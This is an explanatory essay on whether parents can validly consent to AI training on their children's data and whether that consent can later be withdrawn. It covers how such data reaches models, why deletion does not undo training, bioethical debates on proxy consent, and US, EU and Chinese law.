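# Parental consent to AI training on children's data, and whether it can be withdrawn

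## Children's data, trained models and the question of later withdrawal

Parental consent to AI training is a parent or guardian's agreement to let a company, school or hospital use a child's data to build an artificial intelligence model. It is a form of proxy consent, in which one person agrees on behalf of another who cannot legally do so. Research ethics and data protection law have long dealt with parents deciding for children. Machine learning adds a difficulty, because a developer who deletes a child's data may still be running a model trained on it.

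Suppose a couple buys a camera to watch over their newborn daughter, Hanna. One of them taps through the terms, which let the manufacturer train its software on the clips they save. At fourteen, Hanna starts using a chatbot on an account linked to her father's, and he leaves on a setting that lets the company train on her conversations. At eighteen, she finds out about both and wants the companies to delete the clips and chats and remove whatever their models learned from them. The companies can delete the files, but it is much less clear whether they are obliged to remove what the models learned, or whether they could. Parents can accept both of these arrangements today.

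### How children's data reaches training

The chatbot in the story works like ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on conversations from its consumer products unless the user opts out. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent makes that choice. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the training permission, labelled "Improve the model for everyone", as on by default. The teenager can see the setting but cannot change it while the accounts are linked. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so.

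OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes a handover in which notice is given about a week ahead, then the link to the parent's account ends and the user gets full control over the account's settings. The teen protections are removed, but the other settings stay as they were. So a training permission that Hanna's father left on would apparently stay on until she found it and switched it off. The handover includes no step for the conversations she had before she turned eighteen.

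A parent can also pass on a child's data without the child using a device. CuboAi is a camera for watching babies and toddlers sleep, sold by the Taipei company Yun Yun. Under clause 4.7 of CuboAi's *Terms of Service* for European users, the user grants the company a royalty-free right to use "User Content" to run the service and "for improving Yun Yun's AI through training". User content means the photos, videos, sounds and text that users create, so the clause covers what parents capture and save, but it is unclear whether it covers everything the camera films.

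Under clause 4.2, the app asks for the consent of the child's legal representative before sleep analysis or breathing detection first runs, because those features produce health data under the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Clause 4.7 has no separate consent step. The parent accepts it along with the other clauses by using the app, and it has no end date. A separate privacy policy covers the handling of personal data in more detail.

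Parents can have even less say when the data comes from school software. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023) warned that most generative tools, which produce text, images or code, train on what users enter. That version of the guidance, since updated, barred schools from letting pupils' original work train such a tool without consent or a copyright exemption. Consent had to come from a parent if the pupil was under 18, and otherwise from the student. The rule was based on copyright, which pupils hold in what they write but which would not obviously cover a log of clicks and quiz scores.

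Formal consent may mean little in a classroom. Jen King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said in The Markup's *California tried to protect students’ data. Tech companies found loopholes* (2026) that a student cannot realistically opt out of an app that a teacher or coach requires. Large institutions can negotiate protections that families can't. For example, California State University's contract with OpenAI, worth nearly $17 million, bars the company from training on student data. Neither the English guidance nor the Californian reporting names a school product that has trained on pupils' work, so the evidence for this route points to a risk more than to an existing practice.

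Hospitals hold far more detailed records, and researchers can sometimes train models on them without asking parents. Neeley, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TEDDY*, trained a model on the diagnosis histories of 1.6 million patients of Texas Children's Hospital to forecast which illnesses a child will develop. The study had a waiver of informed consent because it used existing records, it posed no more than minimal risk, and asking each patient was impracticable. The researchers removed names and dates but kept each patient's study number, diagnosis codes and age in days at each diagnosis. They included patients up to the age of 25, so some were already adults who could have consented or refused for themselves.

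The same is true of a second hospital model. *PedsFM* (Chanci, Abed and colleagues, 2026) used data from 65,228 hospital stays between 2010 and 2024, all of which included time in a pediatric intensive care unit. A patient admitted at 17 in 2010 is now over 30.

NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes the Foresight project's model as having access to de-identified data on the 57 million people living in England, who must include children. Patients could decline to share their GP records, but ZME Science reported that this opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries. The project later paused over concern about the GP data, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*.

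Web scraping, the automated copying of material from web pages, needs no agreement from anyone. LAION, a German nonprofit, used it to build LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion images and captions on which developers trained popular AI tools. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children in the dataset. One shows a two-year-old touching the fingers of her newborn sister, and the caption and embedded information give both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. A month later Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding another 190 photos, of children from Australia, including one of two boys, aged 3 and 4, with their full names and the name of their preschool in Perth. Its researchers had looked at less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset, or fewer than 6,000 images. Children or their families had posted some of the pictures on personal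 blogs and photo-sharing sites, in some cases a decade before LAION-5B existed. A parent who posts a birthday photo for relatives has agreed to share it with them, but hardly to its use in AI training.

LAION confirmed the finds and promised to remove the photos. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet, and that this was the best protection. By September it had released a new version of the dataset, cleaned up after these reports and the Stanford Internet Observatory's discovery in December 2023 of known child sexual abuse images in the old one. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed the removal of the photos the organisation had reported, by then of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. But the organisation wrote that models trained on the earlier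 version "cannot forget the now removed images".

### Why deleting a file does not change the model

A dataset is a collection of examples. In the Texas study each example is one patient's history, a list of diagnosis codes in order of age. A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, called weights, which determine its outputs. The Texas model has 1,839,488 of them and is tiny by current standards. Training is the process that sets those numbers. The computer feeds in part of a history, the model outputs a probability for each code that could come next, and the training program compares those probabilities with the code that did come next. It then shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form the rule is

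θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t), B(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, B(t) for the batch of examples used at that step, L for the error on the batch, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for the size of the step. Neeley and colleagues used a refined version of this rule, with 32 patients in each batch and five passes through the training data. That comes to roughly 225,000 steps.

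If Hanna's record is in the batch at step 1,000, it changes the weights slightly. Step 1,001 starts from those changed weights, so the adjustment from the next 32 patients also depends slightly on her record, as does every later adjustment. When training ends, the model has no separate entry for her record that an engineer could find and delete. It has hardly more than one weight for each patient in the dataset, and each weight has been shaped by all the patients' records.

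The finished model also runs without the dataset, because the computer calculates forecasts from the weights alone. If a hospital wiped the disk holding all 1.6 million histories, the forecasts would stay the same. Erasing Hanna's file therefore leaves an already trained model unchanged.

The trained model may still contain some of her data. Some models memorise individual examples closely enough for an outsider to recover them, and LAION and Human Rights Watch disagreed about whether models trained on LAION-5B could do this. The Texas team was cautious and withheld the trained model as well as the records, on the ground that both derive from protected patient data.

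Developers often train a model in two stages. Pretraining is the long first stage and uses a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights using a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task. The Texas researchers kept data from 81,847 mothers and infants out of pretraining so that they could later fine-tune the model on mother-and-child pairs. A child's data can enter at either stage. If it enters in pretraining, it influences every model later fine-tuned from that pretrained model, including models for purposes nobody had in mind when the parent agreed.

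When a user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude turns training off, the company stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but the data remains in models it has already trained and in runs already under way, according to its help page *How long do you store my data* (archived in October 2025). OpenAI commits only to keeping new conversations out of training after an opt-out. In *How do you use personal data in model training*, Anthropic also warns that rights to have personal data deleted are limited and that acting on them in a training dataset is complex.

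### What consent needs, and who is giving it

Research ethics and data protection law set much the same conditions for valid consent, though in different words. In the usual shorthand, consent must be informed, specific, free and revocable. This means the person understands what they are agreeing to, agrees to a particular use rather than any future use, could have refused without negative consequences, and can change their mind later.

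Consent to AI training is hard to fit to these conditions. When Hanna's parents accepted the camera's terms, the manufacturer could not have listed the models it would build over the next eighteen years, so it could hardly have informed them. One tap covered both the live video and the training, so their consent was far from specific. Whether consent is freely given depends on the circumstances. Hanna's parents could have bought another camera, but a pupil whose teacher assigns an app has no such choice. If training is on by default, a parent who never opened the settings menu has neither understood it nor chosen it.

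Revocability is the hardest of the four. Withdrawing consent ordinarily stops future use of the data but does not by itself make past use unlawful. For most purposes that is enough, because a company that stops using a file has stopped using the person's data. Past and future use are harder to separate with a trained model, because the company still runs the weights every day after training is over.

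An adult who consents for herself lives with the result, but consent for a child involves the child, the proxy who decides for her, and the adult she will become. Their interests mostly align. A parent who wants a safer cot or a faster diagnosis wants it for the child, and children as a group benefit from models that work on them. Neeley and colleagues point out that only 17 percent of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are labeled for pediatric use, and models trained mostly on adults can misread a child's physiology. Refusing consent for a child therefore also has drawbacks, some of which affect other children.

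But the interests of the father, the child and the adult she will become can differ. The father wants a service that works tonight and may not think about training. The child may mind having her conversations used, but she cannot change the setting. The adult may be embarrassed by what she typed at fourteen, worried about what someone could infer from her medical history, or glad to have helped, and nobody can ask her in advance. A parent's authority has limits even while the child is young, and it is not obvious that it extends to a use that outlasts her childhood.

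Hanna's objection raises two questions. The first is whether her parents' consent still binds her at eighteen, lapses then, or stands until she withdraws it. The second is what anyone can still undo after her data has helped set a model's weights and the developer has built further models on top of them. She could have a right to withdraw even if nobody knows how to remove her data's influence from those models.

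## What a parent's permission can authorise

Whether Hanna's parents could bind her depends on what they had the authority to agree to when she was small. Medical researchers and ethicists have argued since the 1960s about what parents can agree to, because some research on children doesn't benefit the children who take part.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Research Involving Children* (1977), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which the US government set up in 1974 to write ethical guidelines for research on people. The Commission used "consent" only for decisions people make for themselves. A parent who agrees for a child gives "parental permission", and a child who agrees gives "assent", which researchers should seek from the age of seven. A child's objection should be binding at any age, unless the study offers her an important health benefit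 that she cannot get elsewhere.

By that standard, her father's consent alone would not have been enough when Hanna was fourteen. Someone would have had to ask her too, and her refusal would have been decisive. With the chatbot, she could refuse only after unlinking her account from his.

The federal rules based on the Commission's work cover research that the government conducts or funds, so they would not normally cover a camera company training its own software. The reasoning behind them is still relevant, because it concerns what a parent may do with a child's body or privacy to benefit other people.

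### Two standards for deciding for someone else

A proxy can decide in two ways. Under the best interests standard, she chooses what is best for the other person. Under substituted judgement, she chooses what that person would have chosen, judging by their values and past decisions. If a man is unconscious after a crash and his wife knows that he gave blood every year and twice volunteered for drug trials, she can reasonably infer that he would join another trial.

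Nobody can make that inference about a baby. The Catholic priest Byrne wrote in *Non-Therapeutic Experimentation on Children* (1979) that a child "has no history as a moral agent". Newborn Hanna had never kept a secret or done anyone a favour. If her parents had said she would have wanted to help improve the camera, they would have been describing their own values, or their hopes for her.

Substituted judgement is impossible for an infant, who has no history from which to infer a view. At fourteen she did have one, and her father could probably have guessed her view from how she guarded her phone. But he could also have asked her, which is why substituted judgement is mostly unnecessary for a teenager.

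The philosopher Victor Worsfold proposed that a decision for a child is right if she will accept it once she can reason for herself. Stephen Toulmin's weaker version requires only that she could not reasonably object. The National Commission concluded that the lack of a reasonable objection might be necessary for using someone in research but could not be sufficient. Someone other than the child has to decide which objections are reasonable, and researchers may not enrol an adult without asking, even if a refusal would be unreasonable.

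The remaining standard, the child's best interests, is hard to reconcile with AI training. The camera's breathing alerts may well benefit Hanna, but it is hard to see what she gains when the manufacturer trains next year's software on her clips. Read strictly, the standard allows only what is for her own good.

### Ramsey and McCormick

Two theologians had the best-known argument about this in the 1970s. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant at Princeton, took the strict view in *The Patient as Person* (1970). He held that research is a partnership in which investigator and subject are "joint adventurers", and that only the subject's own consent can create it. A young child cannot consent, so in Ramsey's view researchers who enrol her in a study with no bearing on her own treatment are using her as an object for other people's purposes. Her parents may volunteer themselves but not her, because they owe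 her protection.

Risk is secondary in Ramsey's argument. He pointed out that the law protects people from unwanted touching even when it does no damage, and he thought a child could also be wronged without being harmed. On his view, Hanna's parents had no right to give away her clips, even if doing so never caused any harm.

Richard McCormick, a Catholic, replied in 1974. He started from ordinary medical treatment, where everyone accepts a parent's consent. He thought this consent valid because the child would choose to be healthy if she could, since health is a basic good that people ought to pursue. He argued that other people's health is also a good, and that everyone ought to support it when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. The child would therefore also agree to research that helps others, and her parents can agree for her. McCormick required that the research involve no discernible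 risk, pain or inconvenience, and that it promise considerable benefit.

The National Commission found fault with both. People often decline to do what they ought to do, and researchers ask for consent so that people can make that choice themselves. If a duty to help could replace consent, researchers could conscript adults too, and a parent's signature would add nothing. This seems to me a decisive objection to presumed consent, though McCormick's conclusion might be defensible on other grounds.

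The Commission objected that Ramsey's rule would forbid harmless observation and pencil-and-paper tests. It also thought he had applied the idea of using someone merely as a means too broadly, since investigators are not free to do whatever they like with a child.

Byrne settled on a position between the two. He dropped the imagined consent and based the decision on the parents' own responsibility for the child. Parents could permit a harmless procedure, provided they paid attention to how the child reacted, because even a small child usually makes it clear when she does not want to be touched. That safeguard does not help with AI training, because a baby who can pull off a sensor or cry at a stranger cannot react when a computer in a data centre processes her clips two years later.

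William Bartholome, who wrote a paper for the Commission, suggested that taking part could benefit a child by teaching her to help others. He thought this was possible only once she is about five to seven and can understand what she is doing. Children don't gain this benefit from AI training if they don't know they are taking part, whether they are newborns covered by a clause in their parents' contract or teenagers who have never noticed the setting.

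Even McCormick's more permissive view would not allow parents to consent to all training, because it requires a considerable benefit to others. A model that catches childhood illnesses earlier might provide that benefit, but a slightly better baby camera probably would not.

### Minimal risk and the Grimes ruling

In 1983, the US government settled on a compromise that sorts research on children by risk and benefit (Subpart D of part 46 in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). An ethics committee called an institutional review board assigns each study to a category. Every category normally requires both parental permission and the child's assent.

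| Risk to the child | Prospect of benefit | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal | None required | None |
| More than minimal | Direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk and compares well with the alternatives |
| A minor increase over minimal | Vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | The procedures resemble what she already experiences |
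| Any other level | A chance to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem affecting children | Approval at national level |

The National Commission defined minimal risk as the probability and magnitude of harm that healthy children normally encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. When researchers gather information that could harm a child if disclosed, the risk is minimal only if they adequately protect its confidentiality. Sharing the information with people or institutions that may use it against the child makes the risk more than minimal.

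Two of the Commission's eleven members dissented from its recommendation to allow a minor increase over minimal risk, the only recommendation that split the Commission. Some of the majority argued that parents already let children ski and play contact sports, which are riskier and of uncertain benefit. The philosopher Eric Chwang objects that the rules permit harmful research on children who have not agreed to it, and that society should not tolerate this any more than it would for adults. Chwang's comparison with adults gives less reason to object to the Texas hospital model, because the researchers did not ask the adults in its records either.

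In 2001 Maryland's highest court came close to Ramsey's position in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*. The case arose from a Baltimore study of ways to reduce lead paint hazards in rental homes, in which researchers tested the blood of children who lived there. The court declared that parents have no legal authority to enrol a child in research that does not benefit her. It relied on the best interests standard and on a 1944 Supreme Court opinion, which said that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves" but are not free to make martyrs of their children.

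Litton wrote in *Non-Beneficial Pediatric Research and the Best Interests Standard* (2008) that Maryland's legislature later adopted standards in line with the federal rules, but that the court's ruling on parental authority remained law. It was unclear whether the ruling barred even minimal-risk research. Most commentators disagree with the court, because such a ban would slow progress in children's medicine. But the ruling exposed a gap in the law that the Commission had noticed in 1977. Parents clearly had the authority to consent to medical care, but no statute or court decision gave them authority over procedures that did not benefit the child.

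### The right to an open future

All of this concerns harm to the child while she is a child, but Hanna objects at eighteen. The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a way to describe her complaint in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that children have some rights they cannot use yet, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, which adults must hold in trust for them. Parents can violate such a right years in advance by closing off the options. One of his cases was Amish parents who took their children out of school after the eighth grade, which left the children poorly prepared for most other ways of life.

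Hanna could argue that she had a right of this kind to decide who learns from her private life, and that her parents used it up before she could exercise it herself.

The philosopher Claudia Mills doubted that anyone can keep a child's future open in this sense. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003) she argued that every upbringing favours some lives over others, because time spent on one pursuit can't be spent on another, and that a childhood spent sampling everything isn't obviously better than one immersed in a single tradition. If Mills is right, Hanna has to show not only that her parents closed an option, but also that it mattered and that she got too little in return.

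The option is fairly narrow. Hanna can still take up any career or faith, whatever the camera company did with her clips. But parents who raise a child in one language or religion give the child something in place of the alternatives, and it is hard to say what Hanna received in return for the training. Her claim is weaker than that of a child who left school early, though Mills's argument does not refute it.

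*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) raises a similar worry about AI and describes three problems with consent to training. The scope problem is that people cannot foresee everything a generative model might produce from their data. The temporality problem is that withdrawal comes too late for a trained model, and that each further round of training takes the data further from what people agreed to. The "autonomy trap" is that people who consent now may help build systems that later limit their choices, for instance by sorting them by credit risk or imitating their voices.

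Consent to AI training can limit a person's later choices. This is worse when a parent consents for a child than when people consent for themselves, because the child has her choices limited by someone else's decision. Credit scoring is a weak example of this, since a lender's model can learn patterns from other people and rate her as a poor risk at twenty-five whether or not her own record was in the training data. Her parents' refusal would not have protected her. A model that imitates her voice is a better example, because it generally needs recordings of her.

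### Testing the case against parental permission

These concerns suggest a strict argument:

1. A parent may accept a use that does not benefit the child only if its risk is minimal or the child can later undo it.
2. Training on a child's data does not benefit her, carries more than minimal risk, and is impossible for her to undo.
3. Therefore a parent cannot authorise it.

The conclusion holds only if every part of the second line is true.

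The opening rule is questionable because parents make irreversible choices all the time, about where a child grows up, what language she speaks first and which relatives she knows. Ordinary research is often irreversible too. If a clinic measured a girl's height in 1985 and the figure went into a published average, she cannot take it out now, and hardly anyone would say her parents wronged her. The relevant test seems to be lasting harm. Tristram Engelhardt, another of the Commission's contributors, used that test and ruled out research that would leave the child with residual damage.

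The rule is also too lenient in letting a parent accept a serious risk as long as the child could undo the use later. If a classmate gets hold of a girl's private messages when she is twelve, deleting them at eighteen does not repair the damage. A better rule would bar parents from accepting more than a small risk of serious or lasting harm for a use that does not benefit the child.

What a parent can authorise then depends on how risky the training is, which varies a great deal. It seems reasonable to call the Texas hospital model minimal risk, since its records carried no names and the researchers did not release the model. Hanna's chats are more personal, and strangers can question a chatbot trained on them. One conversation among millions usually has little influence on the weights, so the risk to a typical child is probably small. The risk is larger for a child whose words the model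 memorises, and parents cannot know in advance whether this will happen to their child.

Measuring risk against daily life is also a problem. If most children already use apps that train on their data, training starts to count as minimal risk simply because it is common. A company could not fairly cite how common a practice is as evidence that parents may agree to it.

Whether a child can undo the training depends on the developer. A developer that keeps its data and can afford to retrain could rebuild the model without the child's data. Training is therefore often irreversible in practice, but not for every model.

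The claim about benefit is the hardest to judge, because children as a group lose a lot when researchers leave them out. According to a congressional count that Litton cites, only 20 percent of prescription drugs on the US market in 2001 had been tested and approved for children. Doctors had to work out doses from adult studies, sometimes with fatal results. Researchers completed only eleven pediatric studies of marketed drugs between 1990 and 1997. Congress then offered companies longer patent protection for running such studies, and the Food and Drug Administration requested about 800 in the following decade. Training medical models only on adults' data could repeat the mistake.

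Still, a benefit to children in general is not a benefit to Hanna, and a company cannot count what she gains from the rest of its product as a benefit of training. The National Commission held that when a study combines treatment with procedures done purely for knowledge, the treatment's benefits cannot justify the risks of those procedures. By the same reasoning, the camera's breathing alerts may justify filming Hanna in her cot, but the manufacturer would have to justify training on the clips separately.

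The argument therefore does not justify a ban on all training. A parent can plausibly permit a hospital to train a model for children's medicine on records without names, if the hospital controls who can use the model. A parent's authority to give a company an open-ended right to train on recognisable footage of a baby at home is much more doubtful. The risk there may also be small, but nobody can say what the company will build, and the child gets nothing she would not have had anyway.

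### Footage from an infant's head camera

SAYCam is a real dataset that falls between those two cases. In *SAYCam*, Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) describe how three infants wore a head-mounted camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The infants' parents agreed to the recording, and the researchers have transcribed more than 200,000 words of the speech it captured.

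In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on part of this footage, 61 hours of video and speech from one boy, to test how much word learning is possible from ordinary experience without built-in knowledge of language. The model learned to match many everyday words, such as "ball" and "crib", with the right pictures.

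The boy could later object that strangers in laboratories can watch his family at home. The camera pointed away from him and mostly recorded his parents and whoever else was in the room, so part of that objection would be theirs. He might also dislike having been the subject of an experiment that newspapers wrote about. It is harder to see how the model itself harms him, since it matches words to images and does not speak in his voice. By Toulmin's test, he would have a more reasonable objection to the stored footage than to the training.

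Every example the model learned from came from his recordings, so no one could truthfully tell him that his data made little difference. A developer who retrained without the recordings would have nothing left to train on.

At least one youth organisation already objects to parents making such choices. In *Your Child Is Not a Dataset*, published by the National Youth Rights Association, Lyu (2026) criticises parents who use their children's private moments as data for AI. This is an advocate's position, not evidence of how most young people or parents feel.

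The footage is held in Databrary, a restricted library at New York University. Under Databrary's general terms (2020), researchers need approval from their institution and may use recordings only for non-commercial research or education. They may not try to identify or contact the people in them. These limits are much stricter than any in the camera company's clause. However, the terms cover recordings and related data, and it is unclear how far they restrict a model trained on that material.

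Databrary's provisions for withdrawal are weaker than its controls on access. It advises researchers not to promise to destroy recordings, and suggests telling families that the recordings will be stored indefinitely. A participant who wants a recording deleted must contact the original researchers or their institution. Databrary cannot guarantee to recover copies from everyone who has already had access, and it tells researchers to warn families of this.

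The ban on contact also prevents a laboratory using the footage from asking the boy for his own consent at eighteen, though the original team could ask him. *Recontacting Pediatric Research Participants for Consent* (2016) argues that any duty to ask depends on the risks, benefits, cost and feasibility of doing so. Cost is a weak reason not to ask here, because there are only three families.

Narrower permission limits later research. According to *The BabyView dataset* (2024), most earlier projects of this kind did not obtain consent for sharing recordings widely, so other researchers cannot reanalyse many of the major datasets. BabyView, a newer collection of infant head-camera footage, asks families for full consent to sharing and lets them retract any part of a recording for six months after it is made. The child will still be far too young to make that decision when the six months end.

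## Who must consent under current law

Who must consent to the use of a child's data for AI training depends on the child's age and where the child lives, and sometimes on whether the company holding the data trains the model itself or gives the data to another company that does. In some cases, the law doesn't require anyone's consent.

### The American rule for children under 13

In the United States, the main federal law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, sets out the detailed requirements in the COPPA Rule. It published an amended rule on 22 April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it (FTC, 2025). The rule covers online services aimed at children under 13, and other services whose operators know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These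 operators must notify parents and get their "verifiable" consent before collecting, using or disclosing the information. Parents can prove who they are in ways such as using a credit card or sending a photo ID that the operator compares with a picture of their face.

Suppose Hanna, who is nine, uses a storybook app that records her reading aloud. The app's operator needs her parents' consent before it collects the recordings. If the operator also wants to give them to an AI company to train a speech model, the amended rule requires a second, separate consent, and Hanna can keep using the app if her parents refuse. The second consent isn't required for disclosures that are integral to the service, meaning the service cannot work without them. In its commentary on the rule, the FTC wrote that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

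The amended COPPA Rule does not require separate consent for all AI training on children's data, though the headline of Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) could suggest that it does. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025), is more exact and mentions only disclosures.

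The second consent is for disclosures to third parties, meaning anyone except the operator and the companies that support its internal operations. An operator that trains its own speech model on Hanna's recordings is using them without disclosing them, and her parents' first consent covers both collection and use. The operator still has to describe in its online notice how it uses children's data, so it could not rely on that consent for training that the notice left out. But it does not have to ask about training separately, or offer the app to parents who object only to the training.

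The definition of disclosure narrows the requirement further, because it covers only information in identifiable form. An operator could give an AI company Hanna's transcripts without a second consent if everything that identifies her had been removed. It would need that consent to share her recordings, because the rule treats any audio file of a child's voice as personal information. It is less clear whether an operator needs a second consent when it hires a contractor to train a model solely for the operator's own use, which might count as support for internal operations.

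The sentence about AI is also commentary, not part of the rule. A court could in principle disagree about what is integral, though it is hard to see why an app would need to help train another company's model to hear a child read.

The distinction between training by the operator and training by anyone else makes sense as a way to limit how many companies hold copies of a child's recordings. It does less to address what happens to the recordings inside a model, because the weights change in the same way whoever runs the training. The distinction also favours large companies. A company that owns both a children's app and an AI laboratory needs only one parental consent, while a small developer that sends recordings to the same laboratory needs two.

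Some companies told the FTC that a second consent was redundant and would tire parents, and others said it would hinder independent research. The agency replied that a separate choice helps parents decide more deliberately. That argument seems right, and it applies just as well to an operator's own training, because parents installing a storybook app are no more likely to have that in mind.

Operators can record a child's voice without parental consent if they use the recording only to respond to the child's request, for example to play a song on a smart speaker. They must delete the recording immediately afterwards, so they cannot keep it to train AI.

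After consenting, parents can review what an operator has collected from their child, have it deleted, and refuse any further use or collection. The operator may then end the child's access to the service. Parents who later object to training may therefore have to choose between letting it continue and their child losing access.

The amended rule also bans operators from keeping children's data indefinitely. They may keep it only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which they collected it, and must publish a retention policy with a timeframe for deletion. The rule sets no fixed maximum. An operator that names training as a purpose could probably justify keeping recordings to train a planned model, but not to train models it hasn't planned yet.

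COPPA applies only to information that operators collect online from children. The FTC notes, in its discussion of age checks, that information from other sources does not count as personal information under the rule. The rule therefore does not cover a birthday photo that a parent posts and a web scraper copies, or records that a hospital makes. A baby camera is a harder case because it films the child directly, but COPPA probably does not cover it either, since its maker sells the service to parents.

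### Consent in Europe, and training without it

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of six. When a company relies on consent and offers an online service directly to children, Article 8 sets the age from which a child can consent alone. The age is 16, but countries may lower it to as low as 13. Germany has kept 16, while France chose 15 and Sweden 13. For a younger child, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent did so.

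Article 8 does not apply to the baby camera, because its maker offers the service to parents and not directly to a newborn. In that case, the parents' authority to consent comes from each country's family law. Article 8 also does not apply when a company relies on a legal basis other than consent.

For AI training, the other basis is usually legitimate interests. A company can rely on this basis if it has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve that aim, and has checked that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The GDPR requires particular care in this weighing when the person is a child. The company does the weighing itself, but a regulator or court can later overrule it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted in December 2024 that developers can sometimes train models on this basis.

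The largest gap in the law for someone in Hanna's position arises if the company relied on legitimate interests, because then her parents never consented and at eighteen she has no consent to withdraw.

Hanna can object instead, but that right is weaker than the right to withdraw consent. People can withdraw consent without giving a reason, and the company must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. To object, Hanna has to give grounds relating to her own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue. She also has to find out about the training, which is harder without a consent request because a company relying on legitimate interests can disclose it in a privacy policy that neither she nor her father may ever open.

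A switch labelled "use my chats for training" may be either a request for consent or a way to object. Its default setting usually shows which, because the GDPR requires consent to be a clear affirmative act, and leaving a switch alone is not one. A company that trains on teenagers' chats in the EU with the switch on by default must therefore be relying on something other than consent.

There is a reasonable case for allowing some training without consent. A developer that collects millions of web pages often cannot tell whose data they contain, let alone contact every child's parents. A careful assessment by the company might also protect a child better than consent that a parent gives without much thought. But the developer of a chatbot or a camera knows its customers and already asks them about other things, so it can hardly claim that asking for consent is impractical. For those products,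 the case for relying on legitimate interests instead of consent seems weak to me when the data comes from children.

Health data has stricter protection. A company that relies on legitimate interests also needs explicit consent or another specific exception, such as one for scientific research. A camera company that wants to analyse a baby's breathing therefore asks the parents first. Ordinary video of the same baby does not automatically get this protection.

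### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to explicitly recognise legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

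*Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the technology site KIberblick, describes a proposed article that would allow companies to use personal data to develop and run AI models on the basis of legitimate interests. Companies would still have to weigh those interests against the rights of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all use of personal data for AI, whatever the legal basis.

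The new exception would cover health data and other sensitive information only if it ends up in a training set incidentally, not if a company collects it deliberately. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council left the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged. But KIberblick points to a new article on pseudonymised data, where a code replaces each person's name. Such data would no longer count as personal for a recipient who cannot work out who the people are. If a children's hospital gave an outside developer records under study numbers to train a model, the hospital would still be handling personal data, but the developer might not be. A former patient might then have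 no GDPR rights against the developer.

*AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. That overstates the change, since many developers already rely on legitimate interests and would still have to weigh those interests against those of the people whose data they use. The new article would mainly settle a legal dispute in the developers' favour. Parents could still argue that their child's interests outweigh a company's, but would find it much harder to argue that the company needed their consent.

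None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a text. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart.

### When a school agrees for the parents

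American schools often consent in place of parents to the apps they assign. FTC guidance allows this when the operator collects pupils' data for the school's educational purposes and for no other commercial purpose. In 2024 the FTC proposed adding this practice to the COPPA Rule, but it left that part out of the final amendments because the Department of Education was planning changes to the law on student records. The FTC said it would continue to enforce its existing guidance.

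The guidance does not settle whether a school can authorise training that benefits both the school and the company. For example, a maths app that trains on pupils' mistakes may get better at teaching maths, but the company can also sell the improved app elsewhere. The 2024 proposal would have allowed schools to authorise developing and improving the service they use, but not unrelated commercial purposes such as advertising. Under that wording, a school could probably have agreed to training for the maths app, but not for a general chatbot.

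A school's consent is a weaker safeguard than a parent's. A head teacher may be choosing among three apps for six hundred children and cannot give much weight to one family's objections. The school also has its own reasons for wanting an app, such as saving teachers' time.

In Europe, public schools usually rely on their public task as the legal basis for using pupils' data, so they may never ask parents for consent. Parents can object to that use, as they can when the legal basis is legitimate interests. But a company that trains a model for its own purposes needs its own legal basis, because it is not carrying out the school's public task.

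### Guardians' consent in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires a parent or other guardian to consent before a company handles the data of a child under 14. It treats all data about these children as sensitive, so the consent must be separate from agreement to anything else. Teenagers can consent for themselves from age 14.

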